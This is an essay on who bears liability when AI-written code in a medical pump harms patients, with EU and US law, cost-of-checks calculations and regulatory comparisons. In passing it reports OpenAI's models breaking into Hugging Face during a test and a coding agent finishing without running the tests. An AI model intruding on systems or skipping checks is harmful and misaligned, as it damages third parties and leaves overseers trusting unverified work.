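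The directive may also cover the hospital pharmacist's dose spreadsheet. It treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, and it covers a product from its first use in a commercial activity. Januschewsky nevertheless thinks that tools a business makes only for its own use fall outside the new rules because the business never markets them. The Court of Justice held in *Veedfald* (2001) that liability could arise when one hospital prepared a defective fluid and another under the same authority used it on a patient's transplant organ. The European Law Institute suggests that the same reasoning could apply to software that a service provider develops for itself. If so, a patient injured by the spreadsheet could claim against the hospital without proving negligence.

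### National laws are late

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries will miss the 9 December deadline. In late summer 2026, three countries had finished transposing the directive (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Some countries have since made progress on their product liability laws. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria had only a ministry draft by 4 December. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a committee of the Swedish parliament supported a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late.

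A country's delay in adopting the directive could affect a patient's claim, because a directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies. A court in a country that missed the deadline would have to apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive where the wording allows. The delay may make little difference for the pump, since the 1985 rules already cover physical products, but it could determine whether a claim over standalone software or an AI service succeeds.

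The national proposals also differ in substance. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", so patients there might benefit from a presumption more easily. The directive is supposed to prevent countries from being stricter or more lenient than its text, so courts may have to decide whether those versions are allowed.

### Is software a product in the United States?

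American product liability is mostly state law. Many states impose strict liability for defective products, and claimants usually add a claim for negligence. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes the three usual kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the normal production process that affects particular items. A design defect or an inadequate warning affects every item. The wrong divisor would normally be a design defect, because every pump has it.

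The Restatements, influential summaries of American law, define or treat products as tangible things, but the European Law Institute observes that courts no longer rule out treating software as a product. The question may never arise for the dose function, because the pump is a tangible product and the function can make its design defective.

Claims about standalone software are less predictable. Courts have long separated a product from the ideas in it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, by comparing the charts to a compass. Generated code is closer to a chart, because people use it to do a job rather than to learn about a subject.

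Mindy Duffourc, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, argues that the case-by-case approach has produced inconsistent results. Her example, in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), is a gambling app that counted as a product in one state but not in another. She proposes a uniform way to classify digital products. She also proposes a new category of "risk management defects" for those that contain AI because, she argues, the law usually tests a product's fixed condition, while an AI system behaves differently from one occasion to the next.

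Duffourc's problem affects the coding agent much more than the code it produces. A court could ask whether the agent's maker had reasonably managed the risk of wrong code, but that would require evidence about testing, monitoring and available alternatives. The finished dose function always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so the ordinary test for a design defect works for it.

### The component-parts doctrine

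American courts also limit the liability of companies that supply parts. Under section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a supplier is liable if a defect in the part caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design and the integration created a defect that caused the harm. A company that merely sells a sound part doesn't have to investigate every product its customers might make with it.

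For the contractor's dose software, this works much like the European defence. The contractor would be liable for the wrong divisor but normally not for the pounds error, unless it had helped connect its software to the touchscreen.

The agent's maker would probably argue that it sold a general-purpose tool, not a component of the pump. That describes an agent that only returns a function in a chat window well, but it is less accurate if the agent reads the pump's whole codebase, decides where the function belongs and connects it to the touchscreen software. A patient could then compare the maker to a parts supplier that helped design the pump, even though the maker's employees knew nothing about the pump. It isn't clear that a court would accept the comparison.

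### AI cases in American courts

The leading cases are about what chatbots and apps did to their users.

| Case | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A companion chatbot contributed to a boy's suicide | In 2025 a federal judge let product claims about the app's design proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT coached a boy into suicide | Filed in California in August 2025, with no verdict reported by June 2026 |
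| *K.G.M. v. Meta* | The design of social media platforms harmed a young user | A jury found Meta and YouTube liable in 2026 |
| *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* | OpenAI is responsible for breaches by its models and agents | Pending in November 2026 |

The judge in *Garcia* treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. *K.G.M.* involved platforms, not chatbots, and is useful mainly because a jury accepted that software design can be a substantial factor in an injury. The European Law Institute notes that many cases settle, so higher courts have had few chances to clarify the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) presents the California case as a test of whether laws written for people can deal with breaches by AI agents after they happen.

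None of the four cases concerns code that an AI system wrote for another company's product. A developer could distinguish them on the grounds that a chatbot's output goes directly to the injured person, while the coding agent's output passed through an engineer and a manufacturer first. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for other people's content, so it is a poor fit for code that the company's own system generated.

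The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, has been working since 2024 on principles of civil liability for AI. In June 2026, its advisers discussed a second preliminary draft, which deals with the distinction between products and services.

### The European dispute over developers' liability

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people suing over AI under national fault-based rules. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

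The withdrawn proposal would have done little for the pump patient. The coding agent isn't a high-risk system, so the disclosure rule wouldn't have applied. The patient would also have had to show that the AI company was at fault. And the proposal was not meant for cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice that a person then acted on. The agent's maker would describe the engineer's use of the function in roughly those terms.

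The European Parliament returned to the subject on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while the centre-right opposed more regulation. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages", and wanted the law to cover development and testing. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

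The new Product Liability Directive already meets part of van Sparrentak's demand, because it treats an AI system as a product, like a charger. But the AI Act, Kokalari's rulebook, doesn't give injured people a right to compensation or settle who should pay them.

The Product Liability Directive compensates only people, so it does not cover companies such as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into during a test. OpenAI could also argue that it had not yet put the models on the market. Hugging Face would have to rely on national law or American law. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

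In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, discuss another gap: how to assign responsibility along the supply chain. There are at least two proposals. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament, favours holding a single operator strictly liable for each high-risk system. *Law at the Speed of AI* would instead divide an AI system into layers and hold each participant liable for the layers it controls.

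Making a single operator responsible is much easier for an injured person, who doesn't have to work out which layer failed. Dividing liability by layer is fairer between companies, but someone claiming for a broken wrist could end up in a dispute among four technology firms. The Product Liability Directive combines parts of both approaches, since the patient can sue the pump manufacturer for the full damages and the companies can argue about their shares afterwards.

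### Proposals in the US Senate

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim for defective ones. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn circulated in March 2026, also deals with liability for flaws in AI systems. The SAFE AI Act proposes liability for models' unintended actions. That would suit the break-in at Hugging Face better than the pump case, where the coding agent did what the engineer asked but did it badly.

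Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors in professionals' use of AI if the developers published technical information about their models. Its supporters think that a doctor or engineer who understands a tool's limits should be responsible for relying on it.

One argument for making developers liable for more of the harm is that patients sometimes can't get compensation from the product's manufacturer, perhaps because it is bankrupt. Another is that developers know most about their models' recurring mistakes and may now lose little by withholding that knowledge. If one model writes the same wrong divisor for 50 manufacturers, each may have to compensate its own patients while the developer pays nothing.

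Opponents reply that a developer can't know where its code will go or test it there. A company that faced claims over every product containing its output might raise its prices, or forbid medical-device manufacturers to use its agent. Making the developer liable to the patient would also fit the pounds error poorly, because the generated function was correct.

For a product such as the pump, the objections seem stronger when applied to the patient's claim, because the manufacturer already owes the patient full compensation and its insurance can pay if it goes bankrupt. They are weaker when applied to how the manufacturer and the developer split the cost. A developer that knew its model often wrote a wrong divisor and didn't warn its customers should bear part of the cost, and its standard terms shouldn't be able to exclude that liability. The AI LEAD Act would settle whether the agent is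 a product, but a claimant would still have to prove that a defect in the agent caused the overdose.

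## Where a check prevents the most harm for its cost

A company that expects to pay for an injury has a reason to spend money preventing it. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi built a theory of accident law on this idea. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, explain that he wanted to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions, while spreading losses widely and keeping court costs down. He therefore proposed placing liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply.

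A better-known American test is the Hand formula, named after the judge who stated it in 1947. Under it, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a $5,000 safety test would have removed a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 million injury. The expected harm is $10,000, so the company should have run the test. A court applying the formula has to estimate the cost of the precaution, the probability of the accident and the size of the loss, which is hard if the precaution is retraining an AI model.

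Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of their article, proposed making courts' task easier by having them decide only which party was better placed to compare the costs and act on the comparison. That party would pay even if it had been careful, and it would have to work out for itself which precautions were worthwhile.

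Calabresi and Hirschoff also point out that one precaution can prevent many accidents. A $100 device that prevents ten equal accidents costs $10 per accident prevented. The cost of retraining a model can likewise be spread across the accidents it prevents.

### Who can prevent which fault?

The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey applies Calabresi's approach to AI. According to a review on Jotwell, she wants courts to ask whether the user or the developer was in a better position to prevent the harm, instead of attributing each output to a single party. She also sees a role for insurers, which can learn about risks from many customers. An insurer that covers 50 pump manufacturers might notice a recurring coding mistake that each of them had seen only once.

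People who accept the least-cost avoider principle still disagree about which party can prevent harm at the least cost. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, argues in a model bill that frontier developers are best placed to prevent harm because only they have access to the design choices, training data and evaluation results. But the libertarian Cato Institute thinks that if a broker breaks securities rules while using a generic AI model, the broker could probably have prevented the violation more cheaply than the model's provider.

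Both arguments can be right because they concern different faults. The pump manufacturer can't inspect the model's training data, and the model's developer has no way to check the touchscreen.

| Fault | Who can probably prevent it most cheaply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model often writes multiplications that overflow | Model developer | Retraining helps every customer |
| The coding agent finishes without running the tests | Agent's maker | It controls the agent's instructions and tools |
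| The touchscreen passes the weight in pounds | Pump manufacturer | It has both parts of the software |
| A criminal uses the model to attack hospitals | Model developer | It can train the model to refuse and monitor its use |

The ability to pay also matters. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests allocating liability by each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. A small pump manufacturer may be able to find the pounds error at the lowest cost but be unable to compensate 60 patients. Compulsory insurance would address that shortfall better than moving the liability to a rich developer that has never seen the touchscreen.

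### Comparing two checks

A small calculation with invented numbers can show when to check the model and when to check the artifacts. Suppose customers use a model to write *N* artifacts, and each artifact has a probability *p* of containing a dangerous defect. A share *s* of these defects come from errors the model makes repeatedly, and each defect causes harm *H* on average.

A check of the model costs *C* in total. It removes a fraction *m* of the habits before the model writes anything for customers, so the harm it averts is:

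N × p × s × m × H

A check of an artifact costs *c* each time and catches a fraction *a* of all dangerous defects, whether or not they are habits. It is worth paying for when:

p × a × H > c

In this example, the customers write 1 million artifacts, and 1 in 1,000 has a dangerous defect. Of these defects, 40% are habits of the model. The model check costs $1 million and removes half of the habits. Checking an artifact costs $500 and catches 90% of defects. A defect causes $10 million of harm in the 1% of artifacts that are critical and $10,000 in the rest.

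Without any checks, the 10,000 critical artifacts contain about 10 dangerous defects, which cause $100 million of harm, and the 990,000 ordinary artifacts contain about 990, which cause $9.9 million. An artifact check pays for itself only if a defect would cause more than $500 ÷ (0.001 × 0.9), or about $556,000, of harm. A defect causes about $10 million of harm in a critical artifact and about $10,000 in an ordinary one, so the check pays for itself only on critical artifacts.

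| What gets checked | Cost of checks | Harm averted | Harm remaining | Checks plus remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $109.9 million | $109.9 million |
| The model | $1 million | $22.0 million | $87.9 million | $88.9 million |
| Every artifact | $500 million | $98.9 million | $11.0 million | $511.0 million |
| Critical artifacts | $5 million | $90.0 million | $19.9 million | $24.9 million |
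| The model and critical artifacts | $6 million | $94.0 million | $15.9 million | $21.9 million |

The model check prevents $22 of harm for each dollar spent, compared with $18 for checking the critical artifacts. But a regulator that could require only one of them should choose the artifact check, because it prevents about four times as much harm in total. Choosing the model check for its higher return would leave $88 million of harm in place.

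The cheapest policy combines the model check with manufacturers' checks of critical artifacts. The model check prevents $4.0 million of harm beyond what the manufacturers' checks prevent, about half of it in ordinary code that nobody else has a financial reason to check. It would pay for itself even if it prevented harm only in that code, because it costs $1 per artifact rather than $500.

The case for checking critical artifacts doesn't depend much on the exact numbers, since on these figures a check would be worth up to $9,000 per artifact. The case for adding the model check is weaker, because if habits made up only 10% of the defects instead of 40%, it would avert slightly less harm than the $1 million it costs. Nobody knows the true share, since the studies of defect rates in an earlier section didn't measure it.

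A duty to check artifacts should depend on how much harm a defect could do. Aviation's software levels already work this way. Requiring the same check for every piece of generated code would cost far more than the harm it prevented.

### When ordinary code becomes critical

The calculation assumes that people know which artifacts are critical, but engineers may later copy ordinary artifacts into critical systems. If they copied 0.1% of the ordinary artifacts, those 990 artifacts would contain about one dangerous defect, which would cause about $9.9 million of harm, as much as all the ordinary code did before.

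Checking all ordinary code in advance would cost $495 million. Checking code only when it moves into a critical system would cost $495,000 and avert about $8.9 million in harm. Checking everything in advance would make sense only if at least about 5.5% of ordinary code ended up in critical systems. An advance check also couldn't find a fault caused by the new setting, such as one that arises when a second touchscreen supplies values in pounds.

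A duty to check should therefore apply again whenever somebody puts existing code into a safety-critical product. This depends on the engineer noticing that the code has a new use, which is easy when they copy a function into a pump's software but harder when a greenhouse program gradually becomes part of a hospital's temperature controls.

### When the checker has the same blind spots

An AI system that reviews code may miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. If the artifact check caught only 30% of the model's habitual mistakes but still caught 90% of other defects, checking the critical artifacts would avert $66 million of harm instead of $90 million. Adding the model check would then avert another $16 million, four times as much as before, because the artifact check would miss most of the habitual mistakes that the model check removes.

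This makes the model check more valuable as manufacturers replace human reviewers with AI. But the developer's check can have the same problem if a related model grades the results. McDermid and colleagues discuss "deference", a proposed safety argument that uses an AI adviser's assessment as evidence that another AI system is safe. They think this argument is especially vulnerable to failures the two systems share, unless the adviser is a different model trained on different data.

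The calculation also counts only total harm, so ten accidents over ten years count the same as ten in one day. A model's habits can make simultaneous failures more likely. Reed and colleagues warn that financial firms using agents built on similar models could all adopt the same strategy without planning to and suddenly move a market. A date-handling mistake that one model wrote into several brands of pump could stop them all on the same morning, leaving a hospital with no working pumps to switch to. A regulator might reasonably spend more to prevent this than the average harm would justify.

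### When artifacts outlive the model

A model check protects only the code that the model writes afterwards. If the developer finds a harmful coding habit after customers have generated 80% of the artifacts, retraining can help with only the remaining 200,000. If manufacturers already check critical code, retraining would avert about $0.8 million of harm, less than its cost. Warning existing customers could prevent much more harm, but only if they know which model wrote their code.

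Frequent new versions also make the model check more expensive. If customers use four successive versions of the model to write the million artifacts, and each version needs a full $1 million check, the checks cost $4 million in total. That is about equal to the value they add when manufacturers are already checking critical code. Developers can reduce the cost by reusing their tests, but a model trained on old tests may pass them and still have the habit.

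The results of an artifact check stay useful as long as the artifact, its surroundings and its purpose stay the same. This favours artifact checks for a pump that hospitals will use for ten years.

### When nobody downstream will check

Artifact checks depend on someone wanting the artifact to be safe. A criminal who asks a model to write an attack program wants it to do harm, so nobody checks the program for safety after the model writes it.

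If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that somebody uses the model for an attack that causes $10 billion of damage, the expected harm is $10 million. A model check that halved the chance would avert $5 million of that, which is more than the benefit it adds by removing coding mistakes in the main calculation. This probability is invented too, and experts disagree far more about the chance of a catastrophe than about the rate of coding errors. Hospitals and other possible targets can still improve their defences, but they can't examine the attacker's program before it runs.

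Liability works poorly when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. A developer with $5 billion in assets can lose no more than $5 billion to a $10 billion claim, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest of the damage. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless proposes strict liability for frontier developers when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect.

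Ramakrishnan (2026) considers liability after the event inadequate on its own for frontier AI, and in some respects perverse, because society depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate and reduce risks in advance. This argument is persuasive for catastrophic misuse, but it doesn't follow that the same experts should examine the pump's dose function.

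### Will companies pay for the right checks?

The calculation shows which checks are worth their cost to society, but companies decide based on their own costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supports the least-cost avoider principle, but adds that when several parties can reduce the harm, any party that faces no liability may do too little. It also notes that the person who approves an AI system's final step can be liable while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. The pump engineer could be liable in this way while the model's developer is not.

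Making only the party with the lowest prevention cost liable can also fail when companies don't know which party that is. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) study accidents that either of two parties could prevent. Suppose the developer could retrain the model to remove its tendency to produce the overflow, or the manufacturer could catch the overflow with a test, and neither knows what the precaution would cost the other. Each may hope that the other will act or that a court will blame the other. A company that acts also protects the other from liability without being paid for it, so both spend too little on prevention.

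A fine for skipping a required check avoids this problem because it depends only on what the company itself did, so it applies even if the other company catches the mistake. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa concede that they assume an ideal regulator, one that the industry hasn't captured.

Regulating only the product maker can create a different problem. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a game in which a developer builds a general-purpose technology and a specialist adapts it. Both can make the product safer, which increases revenue.

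A weak rule can reduce safety, as an invented example shows. A developer and a specialist both add safety to a product. Each company's revenue equals the product's final safety level, and its costs are half the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, so the final level is 2 and each earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If a rule requires the specialist to deliver a level of at least 1.9, the developer can add nothing and leave all the work to the specialist, which still makes a small profit and so stays in the market. The final level then falls from 2 to 1.9.

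| Minimum safety levels | Added by developer | Added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 for the specialist | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | About 0.1 |
| 1.2 for the developer and 2.4 for the specialist | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

If both companies must meet suitable minimum safety levels, the product becomes safer and both earn more, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

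*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competition between the product makers and uses a different formula for the cost of safety. In this model, minimum standards for either the provider or the product makers increase investment in safety, and Tsoy doesn't find that weak rules backfire. Strict standards reduce profits, though, and could drive the provider out of the market. Without regulation, the provider may still invest too little because it isn't fully paid for the benefits its work brings to others.

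Tsoy assumes that a product maker's safety data is more relevant to its own product than the provider's data. In one illustration, 10,000 of the provider's training examples are worth only 100 of the product maker's. But the provider's examples help every customer. If all examples cost the same, having the provider supply them is cheaper when the model has more than 100 customers.

It is unclear how often weak rules would backfire in practice, since the two studies disagree and neither tests its predictions on real companies. Both also assume that either company can improve safety. This fits the overflow habit but not the pounds error, because no amount of work by the model's developer would reveal which unit the touchscreen uses. The studies support giving the developer some duties, but not reducing the manufacturer's.

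Contracts can weaken a developer's incentives too. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers routinely pass liability to customers who can do little to test or safeguard the model. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that recording a customer as the owner of a deployed system doesn't by itself make that customer responsible for layers it can't control, which is a sensible limit on such contracts.

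If both companies took proper care and a defect still got through, they could share the loss. In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) find that splitting such a loss can work better than placing it all on one party, for example when both are about equally able to reduce the risk. They study an injurer and a victim, but the idea could also apply to two companies. A share of the loss would give the manufacturer a reason to use the agent for less of its critical code, and the developer a reason to be careful about advertising the model for medical work.

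### Rules, liability and the pump

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two systems by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether victims might fail to sue, and how much each system costs to run. The pump manufacturer knows more about its software than any regulator, which favours liability. But its assets may not cover the harm from a fatal defect in thousands of pumps, and a missing session log may protect the agent's maker from a lawsuit. Both problems favour regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone.

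Medical-device law already requires checks on the pump before sale, and product liability law provides compensation if it harms patients. The hospital pharmacist's dose spreadsheet is less protected, because no outside body would normally require a check of it. On the invented figures for critical artifacts, a $500 check would avert $9,000 of expected harm. Rules for the model might make a mistake in the spreadsheet less likely.

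The table compares what each regime does about two possible faults in the pump.

| Regime | Trigger | What it examines | Function leaves out the factor of 60 | Touchscreen supplies pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Supplying the model in the EU, with extra duties for systemic risk | The model | May make the mistake rarer | No effect |
| State laws on frontier developers | Training compute, with most duties also depending on revenue | The developer's safety procedures | Almost no effect | No effect |
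| EU rules for high-risk AI systems | Use in a regulated product or a listed area | The AI system in its setting | Don't apply, because the pump contains no AI system | Don't apply |
| Medical-device rules | Selling the pump for medical use | The pump and its software | Unit tests should find it | Integration tests should find it |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Selling a connected product, such as the veterinary pump | The product's security | Doesn't cover an ordinary calculation error | Covers it only if an attacker could exploit it |
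| Proposed duty to keep provenance records | Using generated code in a safety-critical product | The record of which model wrote the code | Helps find other code from the same model | No effect |
| EU product liability | An injury caused by a defect | The pump, after the injury | Manufacturer compensates the patient | Manufacturer compensates the patient |
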